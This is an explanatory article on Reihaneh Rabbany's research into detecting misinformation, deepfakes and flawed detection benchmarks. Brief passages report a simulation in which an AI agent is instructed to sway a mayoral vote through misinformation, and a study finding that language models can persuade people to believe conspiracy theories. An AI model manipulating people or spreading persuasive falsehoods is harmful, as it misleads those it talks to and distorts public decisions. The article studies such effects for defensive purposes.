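# Reihaneh Rabbany's research on detecting and countering misinformation with AI

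## How did Rabbany's research move from graphs to misinformation and generative AI?

Reihaneh Rabbany is a computer scientist who uses data mining and machine learning to find organised or deceptive activity online. She is an assistant professor at McGill University in Montreal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. According to her Mila profile, *Reihaneh Rabbany*, she earned her doctorate at the University of Alberta and worked at Carnegie Mellon University before joining McGill, where she heads the Complex Data Lab.

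Much of the lab's recent work concerns misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Some writers use "misinformation" only for honest error and "disinformation" for deliberate falsehood. *OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the lab on fake images, uses one term for both because outsiders can seldom tell what the person posting intended. The lab's main tool has become the language model, a system like the one behind ChatGPT that is trained on large amounts of text and can classify or generate text.

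Two collaborators appear throughout this research. Jean-François Godbout is a political scientist at the Université de Montréal who also works at Mila. Kellin Pelrine, who began working on the subject as Rabbany's student, listed both McGill and Mila as affiliations in 2024 and only Mila on a paper published in August 2026.

### Linking advertisements to expose trafficking

Rabbany's earlier work was in graph mining, the search for patterns in data made of items and the links between them. For example, of three advertisements on a classifieds site, the first and second might share an unusual phrase, and the second and third might share a phone number. Following these links puts all three in one group, even though the first and third have nothing in common. Someone reading the advertisements one at a time would have no reason to connect them.

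Police investigating human trafficking face this problem with escort advertisements. *RedThread*, by Rabbany, Bayani and Dubrawski (2018), started from a single lead and searched outward for connected advertisements, using the investigator's feedback to learn which kinds of evidence mattered. *INFOSHIELD*, by Lee, Vajiac and six colleagues including Rabbany (2021), needed no lead. They reasoned that a trafficker typically controls four to six victims and often writes all the advertisements, so small clusters of near-identical text are a warning sign even when no single advertisement looks suspicious.

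InfoShield works in two passes. The first finds the most distinctive phrases in each advertisement, up to five words long, and links the advertisement to each phrase. Advertisements connected by these links, directly or through other advertisements, form a rough cluster. A single shared phrase is enough to connect two advertisements, so this pass is quick but can group advertisements that don't belong together.

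The second pass looks inside each cluster for templates. A template is a run of fixed words with gaps, such as "This is a great *, and the * dollar price is great", where each asterisk marks a slot whose content varies. To decide whether a template is worth having, InfoShield counts the bits needed to store everything:

total cost = C(M) + C(D|M)

C(M) is the space needed to write down the templates, and C(D|M) is the space needed to write down the documents once the templates are known. The second term covers the contents of the slots and every inserted, deleted or substituted word. If ten advertisements differ only in a name and a price, one template and ten short lists take far less space than ten full texts. If the advertisements are unrelated, the corrections take more space than the template saves, and InfoShield drops the template. Users therefore don't need to choose a similarity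 threshold. The output marks the common wording and the varying parts, so an investigator can check it by eye.

Lee and colleagues tested InfoShield on 10,265 advertisements that experts had rated for signs of trafficking. Of the advertisements it flagged, 84.8% carried a trafficking label (its precision), but it found only 50.7% of all the advertisements with that label (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 63.5 out of 100. A neural network trained on labelled advertisements had lower precision, 71.4%, and higher recall, 62.2%, for an F1 of 66.5. Lee and colleagues preferred higher precision because police lack time to pursue every case and had already abandoned earlier tools over false alarms. The three-point gap in F1 also means little because the labels were unreliable. Among advertisements with exactly the same text,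 40% had received conflicting ratings.

According to Mila's account of the project, the team could not publish examples without endangering victims, so they looked for public data with the same kind of repetition and found it in Twitter bots. On two test sets of tweets, where half the accounts were genuine and half were automated, InfoShield achieved F1 scores of 92.1 and 92.6. It used only the text, while the specialised bot detectors it was compared with also used data such as retweets and posting times. The best of those detectors scored 97.7 on the first set and 92.3 on the second.

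So the approach carried over to social media, where researchers could look for coordination across many posts instead of judging each one alone. Because it detects copying rather than falsehood, it can flag a campaign that repeats a true statement and miss a false rumour that begins with one sincere person.

### The grant and the study of partisanship

In 2020 CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, gave Rabbany and Godbout a Catalyst grant for their project "Being politic smart in the age of misinformation". The grant paid for the first two years of their collaboration. In the CIFAR profile *Reihaneh Rabbany, Mila* (Brooks, 2025), Rabbany said it "gave us the kickstart to bring the team together" and helped them win further funding.

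For *Online Partisan Polarization of COVID-19*, Sacha Lévy, Gabrielle Desrosiers-Brisebois, André Blais and others in Rabbany's group analysed more than 380 million posts from around the 2020 US presidential election, drawn from Twitter and from Parler, a smaller network popular with the American right. The team devised a measure of how far discussion divided along party lines, tracked it over time, and sorted posts by topic, with categories for lockdowns, masks, vaccines and everything else. Peaks in polarization coincided with divisive events such as the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Parler had more negative discussion of lockdowns and masks, though not much about vaccines, while Twitter was more balanced. The conversations on the two networks were largely unrelated.

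That last result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from one platform to "social media". However, the measure tracks division rather than falsehood. Two camps can be far apart when only one of them is wrong, or when both argue from accurate facts. Godbout, Rabbany and Pelrine wrote two further papers in this line, on polarization during a campaign (2022) and on predicting Twitter users' party (2024), both included in *Current Research*, Godbout's list of joint work with the lab.

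Judging whether claims were true required reading the claims themselves. Pelrine and Rabbany had begun this work in 2021 by comparing language models as misinformation detectors, and in 2023 the group tested GPT-4 on the task. This research led to Veracity, their public fact-checking tool. The lab also began studying how generative AI would affect the information people see.

### A simulated election

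Running a disinformation campaign on a real town as an experiment would be unethical, so Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) built a simulated town called Storhampton in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*. They populated it with AI agents and gave each one a personality, a set of memories and an account on a private server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the agents' behaviour. Over one simulated day, the agents read and wrote posts in half-hour steps, and at every step the researchers asked each agent how it would vote for mayor. The candidates were Bill, who promised tax breaks and jobs, and Bradley, who promised environmental regulation and social programmes.

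The team ran three versions, each with 20 agents and again with 100. In the control version, Bradley began ahead and lost his lead over the day. In the second, the researchers made every voter believe that only a stable job mattered, and Bill led from the start. In the third, they changed a single voter, Glenn, and told him to win support for Bill by underhand means, including misinformation. With 20 agents, Bradley's lead had almost disappeared after five steps, but with 100 the vote looked much like the control.

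Puelma Touzel and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since one manipulator makes up 5% of a town of 20 but only 1% of a town of 100. That may be right, but the evidence is limited. The paper describes one run of each version at each size, and Bradley's lead also vanished in the control version, so Glenn at most sped up a decline already under way. The study is better taken as a demonstration that such experiments are possible and cheap (about $10 for a day with 20 agents) than as a finding about voters. A follow-up, *SandboxSocial* (2025), let agents handle images, drew their personas from real Reddit users' posts and added a local newspaper. According to its ethics statement, the simulator is suited to gathering intuitions and spotting situations worth investigating, but should not be expected to match the real world.

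According to the 2024 paper, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and Austin Welch did much of the building, and Welch set up the Mastodon server. Rabbany, Godbout and Pelrine advised. Godbout also led the social science, and Pelrine managed the project and supplied its central motivation, that the field lacked any way to experiment. The contribution statement for *SandboxSocial* divides the work similarly. Rabbany was a senior adviser on these projects, so it would be wrong to credit her personally with each design.

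### Fake images, in the laboratory and in an election

Deepfakes are images, video or audio that AI has fabricated or altered, often to show real people. Livernoche and colleagues, with Rabbany as last author, wanted to build a detector that would work on the deepfakes people encounter online. Older training datasets consisted largely of face swaps made with outdated software. Their dataset, *OpenFake*, contains three million real images and 963,000 synthetic ones from 18 generators. The researchers chose real images that showed faces or newsworthy events, used a model to describe each one, and gave the descriptions to the generators. The real and fake images therefore depict similar things, so a detector cannot succeed by learning, for example, that fakes tend to be fantasy art.

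They also tested 100 people, who each looked at 12 real and 12 synthetic images and judged them correctly 71% of the time. For images from Google's Imagen 3, the rate was 49%, no better than guessing.

The more informative test used pictures from social media, 1,057 real and 163 that the team had identified as fake. The detector trained on *OpenFake* caught 86.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the real images, for an F1 of 86. The same model trained on an older collection, GenImage, caught 4.3% of the fakes, for an F1 of 8. It still classified 87% of the images correctly (its accuracy) because most of the images were real and it labeled nearly every image real.

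That is why much of the lab's work reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and counts all classes equally. The GenImage detector has an F1 of about 93 on real images and 8 on fakes, so its macro F1 is about 51.

The 86 figure probably overstates the *OpenFake* detector's performance somewhat. Livernoche and colleagues discarded images they could not confirm as real or fake, and acknowledge that the hardest fakes may have been among them. Coverage of generators also matters. In the main test, the detector caught about 97% or more of the images from every generator except Recraft v3, where it caught 70%. Because image generators change quickly, the team set up a public game in which players try to fool the detector, and the images that succeed are added to the collection.

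The lab then used a related detector to measure how many fake images circulated around the Canadian federal election of April 28, 2025. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, including Godbout and Rabbany, collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days. The detector flagged 5.9% of the images as fake. It misses about a fifth of fakes and wrongly flags just under 1% of real pictures. If those error rates hold here, the true share is nearer 6.6%.

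A vision-language model sorted the flagged posts by apparent purpose. Just under half were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. On X, deepfakes of every kind drew 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Fabrications realistic enough to pass for news photographs were rarer than most other kinds but drew more views than the openly defamatory or hateful ones.

Across the study's three platforms, 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts were deepfakes, compared with 3.9% from left-leaning accounts. This comparison needs some care because most of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where deepfakes were rare across the political spectrum. On X alone, the gap was smaller, with 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones, and on Bluesky the left-leaning rate was slightly higher.

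### Back to graphs: rating websites by their links

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, including Rabbany, Godbout and Pelrine, returned to graph mining at the scale of the web in *CrediBench* (2025). The graph connects websites through the hyperlinks between them. A monthly snapshot holds 45 to 51 million sites and more than a billion links, together with text from the sites' pages. The idea is that a site's neighbours reveal something about it, much as an advertisement's neighbours did in the trafficking work.

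The team made two numerical summaries of every site, one from a language model that had processed the site's text and one from a graph neural network, a model that builds its description of each item from the items linked to it. They then trained a classifier on both summaries to label sites credible or not. In the December 2024 snapshot, the best text-only version was right 73% of the time and the links-only version 69%. Combining text and links raised accuracy to 84%, and averaging over three months brought it to 85%. The best earlier method the team tried was right 56% of the time.

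The headline figure is weaker evidence about misinformation than it seems, because only 4,818 of the 662,575 labeled sites came from lists of misinformation sites. The great majority came from collections built to study phishing, the theft of passwords and other data through fake websites. When Kondrup and colleagues trained the classifier on the misinformation lists alone and tested it on all types of site, accuracy fell to 47%.

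A second experiment, closer to the lab's purpose, used 11,520 news sites that experts had scored for quality between 0 and 1. The combined model's predictions were off from the experts' scores by 0.107 on average. That is a moderate improvement over the best earlier method, which was off by 0.145, and over always guessing the average score, which would be off by 0.167.

Links also go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the hyperlinks in the three monthly snapshots appeared in all three. A links-only model trained on October's data dropped from 73% accuracy to 48% when the team applied it to November's, while the accuracy of a model that also used text barely changed.

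### How much harm does misinformation do?

Rabbany told Brooks that the work matters because "the way that we act and make decisions in society is highly influenced" by information. She gave the example of COVID-19, when online material affected whether people were willing to be vaccinated, sometimes with lives at stake. She added that false beliefs can shape public opinion, which politicians respond to. Kondrup and colleagues go further and call misinformation's harm to democracy, public health and social cohesion well documented.

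Other researchers think the harm is overstated because most people see little false material and seeing it changes few minds. The lab's own election study supports the first point, at least for one week on X, when one view in a thousand was of a harmful deepfake. Kondrup and colleagues themselves cite an experiment relevant to the second point, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. It found that reshared posts spread political news more widely but had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

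One reply is that averages hide the cases that matter. Livernoche and Musulan's team think the danger lies in a few credible fakes at a tense moment. Their finding that realistic fakes drew more views than most political ones is consistent with this, but it does not show that anyone believed them. Another reply is that 2025 may be a poor guide to what came after. Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, reported in November that a different McGill group, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, had found at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that made real influencers appear to say things they had not said. About 3,000 of their videos, some of them about Alberta's referendum, drew more than 20 million views in three months. The two results do not conflict, because the 2025 study looked only at still images and did not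 cover either platform. Twenty million views is also less than it sounds, since it averages under 7,000 a video, and its scale is hard to judge without knowing how many views political videos received in total.

View counts cannot settle the second point because they don't measure what people came to believe. Experiments on persuasion provide more direct evidence. Thomas Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. That makes it harder to argue that false material never changes minds, but a conversation with a persuasive chatbot is a much more intense exposure than briefly seeing a post in a feed.

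## Why do detectors that do well in tests fail on new claims?

A misinformation detector is useful only if it works on claims that nobody has checked yet. This requires generalization, which means performing well on claims, topics or periods that differ from the training data. Published tests are often easier because they split one collection of labelled posts into a training set and a test set, so the test posts resemble the training posts in ways that future posts may not.

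### Familiar events and new ones

In 2021, before ChatGPT, many groups were building specialised detectors that combined a post's text with other data, such as replies or details of the users who shared it. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) fine-tuned nine ordinary language models to see how they would compare. Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of one task. The team added a single layer to each model that turned its numerical summary of a tweet into a label such as "true" or "false". Training then gradually adjusted both the new layer and the original model to make the correct labels more likely.

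One of their datasets, PHEME, contains 6,425 tweets about nine news events. Its creators grouped the tweets by story and marked each story true, false or unverified. Pelrine and colleagues divided the true and false tweets at random into training and test sets. A model called RoBERTa scored 93.2 macro F1, while the best specialised system had scored 82.5 despite also using information about users and how posts spread. BERT-Tiny, which has about a hundredth of RoBERTa's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), almost matched the specialised system at 81.6.

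The team also trained the models on four events and tested them on a fifth, the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. RoBERTa scored 29.0, no better than guessing, and the best specialised system scored 51.3. This test had three labels instead of two, which makes it harder, but that explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa scored 87.7 when Pelrine and colleagues mixed tweets from the same five events at random with all three labels.

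Pelrine and colleagues think the models had learned the topics of the training events too closely. In PHEME, tweets about the same story share a label, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can do well by recognising the story. The exact scores on the unseen event deserve less weight because the team tested only one event and ran each model once. But the drop is too large to be an accident, and it affected all nine models.

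### Judging a tweet by its ID number

Pelrine and colleagues also found that a classifier could do well on Twitter15, a popular dataset, without using the text of the tweets. The dataset has 1,490 tweets in four classes of about equal size: true, false, unverified and "non-rumour", meaning an ordinary tweet. Twitter generates each tweet's ID number partly from the time of posting, so the first few digits show roughly when the tweet was posted.

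The team gave only the first digits of each tweet's ID to a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts tweets by whether the number is above or below certain values. With four equal classes, guessing would score about 25. This classifier should score about the same, because the first digits show only a tweet's approximate date, which is almost no help in judging whether it is true. It scored 72.1 with two digits and 80.1 with three. The best published system, which analysed the words and the users, had reached 91.0.

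The cause is how researchers collected the tweets. They found rumours on the fact-checking sites Snopes and Emergent and searched for tweets about them, but took the ordinary tweets from Twitter's free data stream. The ordinary tweets therefore cluster in a different period from the rumours, and the random forest identified them almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.2. Dates also help separate true rumours from false ones, because each story produces a burst of tweets with the same label.

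This is a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Even a detector that gets only the text, without the ID, can infer the date from the words. For example, "Clinton" and "Trump" became common on Twitter during the 2016 US election campaign. No tweet labelled true in Twitter15 or a similar dataset, Twitter16, contains either name, so a model could learn never to label a tweet true if it mentions a candidate. Repeated tweets can also create spurious correlations. Twitter16 has 12 exact copies and five near copies of one false tweet about Steve Jobs, which makes "Steve" a strong predictor of the false label.

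The ID test shows that a high score on these datasets is poor evidence that a detector can recognise falsehood, though it does not prove that any particular detector relied on such cues. Pelrine and colleagues suggested replacing the true tweets with others from the same period as the false ones, so that the date no longer helps, but they doubted that this would fix the problem with words like "Steve". Better collection is possible, since the ID digits predicted labels no better than chance on WNUT-2020, a set of tweets about COVID-19.

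### Checking the datasets themselves

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, including Rabbany, Godbout and Pelrine, collected 75 datasets to find out how common such problems were (*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, 2024). They closely examined 36 datasets of claims one or two sentences long and nine datasets of longer passages.

They checked for telltale words by giving a random forest only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. If those words predicted truth much better than chance, a detector could score well without using the claims' meaning. Six of the 26 claim datasets they could test this way had this problem, as did six of the eight sets of longer passages. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of political tweets, all 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are labelled false, along with 99.6% of those that mention Biden. A detector trained on this data could learn to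 label almost any statement about either politician false. In IFND, an Indian dataset, the word "fact" appears in 9,367 false items and 17 true ones, probably because the false items came from news sites' fact-checking columns.

Only 19 of the datasets included dates or tweet IDs. On seven of these, a random forest given nothing but the time separated true from false with a macro F1 above 70, where chance is about 50. The worst was BanFakeNews, a set of Bangla news articles, where it scored 98.3.

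Thibault and colleagues also asked whether each claim, as written, contains enough information for anyone to judge it, which they call feasibility. Their example is "The senator said the earth is flat." The claim is about what a senator said, not the shape of the earth, so no one can check it without knowing which senator. If a dataset labels this sentence "false", a detector that gives the same answer has either guessed correctly or found a shortcut.

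Eight experts, three of whom co-wrote the guide, rated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each. They sorted the claims into those that an AI system could judge as written, those it could judge after a web search, and those it could not judge even then. GPT-4o-mini rated another 8,700 claims. All nine raters, including GPT-4o-mini, found at least half of their claims impossible to judge without a search.

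Even assuming a detector could search, only five of the 29 datasets met the team's threshold of at least 75% feasible claims. Four of the five take their claims from Wikipedia or collections of questions, rather than from what people post or politicians say. So the datasets with the clearest claims tend to be the least like the material a detector would face in use. The lab's own LIAR-New was among the 24 that failed, although it passed the word and date checks and, unusually, marks which statements lack context.

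These ratings involve judgement. When two or more experts rated the same claim, they agreed 77% of the time. A majority vote may not settle a disagreement, because one person can show that a claim is ambiguous by finding a second plausible meaning that everyone else missed. Thibault and colleagues therefore calculated the results with ties resolved each way and reported the average. Even when every tie counted as feasible, many datasets had a large share of impossible claims.

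GPT-4o generally did better on datasets with more feasible claims (a correlation of 0.56), but knowing whether a particular claim was feasible barely helped predict whether the model would judge it correctly. A model can guess correctly on an infeasible claim and still misjudge a feasible one.

### When the answer key is wrong

Shortcuts make detectors look better than they are, but Thibault and colleagues found a problem that makes systems able to explain their answers look worse than they are. One dataset labels "Vietnam is a place" as true. A language model marked it false because Vietnam is not just a place but a country. The answer is pedantic, but it doesn't show ignorance about Vietnam. A model's answer can also differ from the dataset's label because the facts have changed since the claim was checked. In 2020, fact-checkers rated as false a claim that the label on Lysol disinfectant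 said it had been tested against the new coronavirus. The manufacturer later tested a Lysol product against the virus, so a model that looked up the claim afterwards called it true.

To see how often this happens, two of the guide's authors reviewed 100 answers on LIAR-New from a version of GPT-4 that could search the web. All 100 differed from the verdict of PolitiFact, the fact-checking site the statements came from. After reading each statement, the model's reasoning and PolitiFact's article, the reviewers judged the reasoning valid in 55 cases, wrong in 30 and open to interpretation in 15.

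The figure of 55 is less certain than it looks. Working separately, the two reviewers agreed on only 60 of the 100 answers, and both judged the reasoning valid in just 38. They added the other 17 after discussing their disagreements. With a sample of 100, chance could also move the result by about ten points either way. Still, even 38 is a large number of defensible answers to count as errors, and the reviewers found similar numbers on two other datasets.

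An answer can also be "valid" without being useful. PolitiFact rated one statement false because it came with a fake video. The statement did not mention the video and would be true by itself, so the reviewers accepted the model's answer as valid. Someone who asked about the statement after watching the video would still be misinformed.

Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy and F1 give a reasonable lower limit on how well these systems perform but a very poor upper one. A gap of a few points between two systems may mean nothing. They tried to automate the review by having GPT-4 score how far an answer contradicted the fact-checkers' article. Its scores matched the human verdicts 68% of the time, even with the cut-off chosen to give the best match. This is only slightly better than calling every answer valid, which would have matched 65% of the time, since 55 of the 85 "wrong" answers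 on which the reviewers reached a clear verdict were valid.

The guide mainly proposes a practice called Evaluation Quality Assurance. Researchers who present a new detector would have to explain, as part of their method, why their data and scoring can support their conclusions. At a minimum, they would read 25 random examples that the detector got right and 25 that it got wrong, looking at the claim, the detector's answer and the official label for each. They would also run checks like those for words, dates and feasibility, and report the problems they could not rule out, such as having tested on data from only one country.

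Reading 50 examples takes little time and would reveal a dataset in which a quarter of the claims are impossible to judge. The automated checks are essential for finding a date problem like the one in Twitter15, because each tweet looks normal by itself and the pattern appears only across the collection. Thibault and colleagues have not tested whether the practice leads to detectors that work better on new claims.

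### What other researchers have found

Xiao and Mayer (2023), working independently at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion in *SoK*, a review whose current version covers 248 papers. About 70% of the papers that report results give an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Xiao and Mayer found that many of these detectors rely on indirect signs of falsehood, such as emotional language, and that few researchers test on new topics or in real time. In 42% of the papers on news articles, researchers trained and tested a detector on the same topic, much like the random split of PHEME.

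Xiao and Mayer also reran a published detector that was 99.5% accurate on ISOT, a dataset whose true articles all came from Reuters. Thibault and colleagues had also flagged ISOT, after finding that common words alone were enough to score 91.8 on it and dates alone 87.7. Xiao and Mayer gave the detector 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*. In half of each set, they changed names, figures and verbs to make the articles false without altering their style. Accuracy fell to 51% on the Reuters set and 49% on the *Times* set.

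Xiao and Mayer suspect that the detector had learned to recognise Reuters' house style instead of learning to tell true articles from false ones. The results only partly support this. If the detector treated Reuters' style as a sign of truth, it should have accepted the edited Reuters articles, but it rejected nearly all of them, including every one that was still true. The experiment shows that the detector did not respond to the facts, but it does not identify which features the detector used.

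Xiao and Mayer conclude in their review that fully automated detection has limited value against misinformation written by people. Their conclusion is more negative than the lab's, partly because they focused on older kinds of detector and left a fuller discussion of large language models to later work. Thibault and colleagues argue that standard scores underrate some systems, but their argument applies mainly to these newer models.

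Detectors can also do worse on ordinary people's posts than on material from news organisations. In *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, Belanger (2026) argues that social media datasets hide this weakness because they contain so much news material. She assembled 1,032 claims, half of them true, with equal numbers from news organisations and ordinary users. On health claims, language models given a few worked examples had an estimated 88% chance of being right about news content and 77% about users' posts. The gap varied by subject, and in politics the fine-tuned models did slightly better on users' posts. Because the two groups contain different claims, some of the gap may come from how difficult the claims are rather than from who wrote them.

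In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested shortcuts more directly by reversing them. In one experiment, they trained detectors on data where emotional tone was linked to truth or falsehood in one way, then tested them on data where the link was reversed. A detector built on the language model DeBERTa got 31.0% of PHEME tweets right in this test, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size. On some other datasets, the reversal made little difference.

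Wan and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite posts from 16 datasets in a formal or informal tone, and again reversed the pattern between training and testing. The DeBERTa detector's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. This is a deliberate worst case, since the link between tone and truth would hardly ever reverse so completely in real posts. But a score far below 50% shows that the detector was relying on tone.

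The scores of two language models that answered from instructions alone, without training on the datasets, barely changed: Llama 3 went from 58.8% to 56.4% and Mistral from 53.9% to 54.3%. These models had no chance to learn the misleading pattern, but random guessing would have been just as stable and almost as accurate. Thibault and colleagues saw a similar contrast on Twitter16, where GPT-4 scored 55.8 without a search and a random forest given only the date scored 95.9. GPT-4's score is the more realistic guide to performance on new tweets, though it may be too high if the model saw some of the dataset during training.

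## Can a language model judge a claim, and tell when it cannot?

The detectors in the lab's 2021 comparison learned from labelled posts and picked up misleading cues along with useful ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could rate a claim from instructions alone. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tested whether that made it a better judge. Their results apply to the models of that time.

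The team argued that there is "no path to a perfect classifier". Some claims leave out facts that nobody can recover from the text, and a model cannot have learned about events after its training. If some errors are unavoidable, a useful system has to show which of its answers people can rely on. A confident wrong verdict may do more harm than none, because someone may accept it instead of looking for evidence.

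### Building LIAR-New

Researchers often test detectors on LIAR, a set of nearly 13,000 political statements rated by PolitiFact. GPT-4 might have seen those ratings during training, so Pelrine and colleagues collected 1,957 newer statements, which PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and mid-November 2022. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so they excluded 27 statements from that month from their experiments, leaving about 1,930. Two native French speakers also translated every statement into French by hand.

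PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire", which means false and ridiculous. The team counted the top three as true and the bottom three as false, which makes about 85% of LIAR-New false. A program that always answered "false" would therefore be about 85% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only about 46.

LIAR-New also labels each statement by how feasible it is to judge. The 927 Possible statements are clear as written or lack only minor details. The 581 Hard statements lack important context that someone might still work out, as in "Senator X is against the $15 million cut." The 449 Impossible statements lack context that nobody can recover, or make no claim at all, such as "On taxes".

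These boundaries are approximate. In a first attempt with only two labels, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements. The team then added the Hard label and a third annotator, and all three annotators labelled every statement. For 342 statements, one annotator still chose Possible and another chose Impossible, and the annotators had to reread or discuss them.

### GPT-4 against a trained detector

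The team asked GPT-4 for a truth score from 0 to 100 and split the scores at 50, which gave a macro F1 of 60.5 on LIAR-New. A binary prompt that asked for 0 or 1 reached 68.8. GPT-4 sometimes replied "0.5" anyway, so the team wrote a third version that allowed this answer when the model was uncertain or the statement lacked context.

For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, the strongest model in the 2021 study, on LIAR. Each cell below gives accuracy, then macro F1. The last column covers only the statements that GPT-4 answered with 0 or 1.

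| Statements | GPT-4, binary | RoBERTa | GPT-4, "0.5" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0 / 73.7 | 79.4 / 57.3 | 94.4 / 75.1 |
| Hard | 74.0 / 68.8 | 63.9 / 60.9 | 86.5 / 78.4 |
| Impossible | 71.0 / 58.5 | 83.6 / 71.5 | 91.4 / 70.4 |
| All | 81.2 / 68.8 | 75.8 / 64.0 | 92.3 / 76.8 |

GPT-4's accuracy with the binary prompt fell as context went missing, as expected of a system that relies on what a statement means. RoBERTa did best on the Impossible statements, whose text lacks the information needed to judge them, so it must have used something else. Always answering "false" cannot explain this result, because any constant answer has a macro F1 below 50.

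The most likely explanation is that RoBERTa had learned spurious correlations from what PolitiFact chooses to check, such as typical topics and wording. Some claims in LIAR's test set closely resemble claims in its training set. For example, the test set has a claim about doubling "the production of clean energy", and the training set has one about doubling "our use of renewable energy". The LIAR claims that only RoBERTa judged correctly were, on average, more similar to training examples than those that only GPT-4 judged correctly. This comparison does not show which cues RoBERTa used on the Impossible statements, and some of those statements may be mislabeled.

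GPT-4 had little or no advantage on LIAR itself. Its accuracy with the binary prompt was 66.5%, against 64.7% for RoBERTa and 66.7% for ConvBERT, another fine-tuned model. Its advantage was larger on CT-FAN-22, a set of articles from 20 fact-checking sites. GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 42.8 on the English articles, while RoBERTa, still trained on LIAR, had 26.8. The best earlier system had 33.9, even though its developers trained it on CT-FAN-22.

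### The price of declining to answer

When the prompt allowed "0.5", GPT-4 declined to judge 906 of the roughly 1,930 statements: 306 Impossible, 352 Hard and 248 Possible. That was about two-thirds of the Impossible statements and just over a quarter of the Possible ones. Some of these Possible statements may have concerned events after its training, in which case declining was reasonable. GPT-4 still gave a verdict on about 140 Impossible statements.

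When GPT-4 had to judge all 1,930 statements, it was right on 81.2% and made about 363 errors. When it could decline, it answered 1,024 and was right on 92.3% of those, with about 79 errors. Declining avoided about 284 errors, but it also reduced the number of correct verdicts from about 1,567 to 945, a loss of a little more than two correct verdicts for every error avoided.

With all 906 unanswered statements counted, letting the model decline is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a missing one (906 / 284). The real loss is somewhat smaller than this count, because some of the lost verdicts were lucky guesses on statements that nobody could judge. The harm of a missing verdict also depends on the user, since a newsroom could pass declined claims to its staff, but a member of the public may have no other way to check them. The loss was larger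 still on LIAR, where GPT-4 declined 914 of 1,267 statements and was right on 82.2% of the rest.

Researchers call this trade-off selective prediction, and *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies the same framework to newer fact-checking systems. When a model can only answer or decline, every user gets the same trade-off. If it attached a reliable confidence figure to each verdict, users could set their own threshold.

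### Measuring and improving confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

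Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 48 right, or 80%. It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, or 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², calculated separately for each answer, where p is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The same 100 verdicts have a Brier score of (48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.198.

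Lower is better on both measures, but a model with a low ECE can still be useless. If a model is right 67% of the time and always states 67% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't show which answers to trust. Its Brier score would be 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

GPT-4's raw truth scores were poorly calibrated. Pelrine and colleagues corrected them with Platt's method, which uses labelled claims to fit a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.059. However, the corrected scores were seldom close to 0 or 1, so claims were rarely rated as clearly true or false.

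Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, used repeated answers to estimate GPT-4's uncertainty. They had it analyse each LIAR claim and score it from 0 to 100 ten times, with its randomness setting turned up. Their best measure was the average distance of the ten scores from 50. For example, scores of 85, 90 and 95 are 40 points from 50 on average, which counts as confident, while 40, 55 and 60 are only about 8 points away.

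They also showed GPT-4 an answer it had produced with the randomness turned off and asked how certain it was. The final figure was a weighted average:

confidence = α × (measure from repeated answers) + (1 − α) × (stated confidence)

The best α for this measure was 0.9, which gave stated confidence only a tenth of the weight. The ECE was 0.260 with stated confidence alone, 0.139 with the repeated answers alone, and 0.076 with the two combined.

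The Brier score, however, got worse, rising from 0.291 for the repeated answers to 0.334 for the combination. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 earned by stating 50% every time. They are also hard to reconcile with the low ECE, because the Brier score should normally be about 0.25 or less when confidence is close to accuracy in every group. One of the measurements may contain an error, so the drop in ECE is weak evidence that the method shows users which verdicts to trust.

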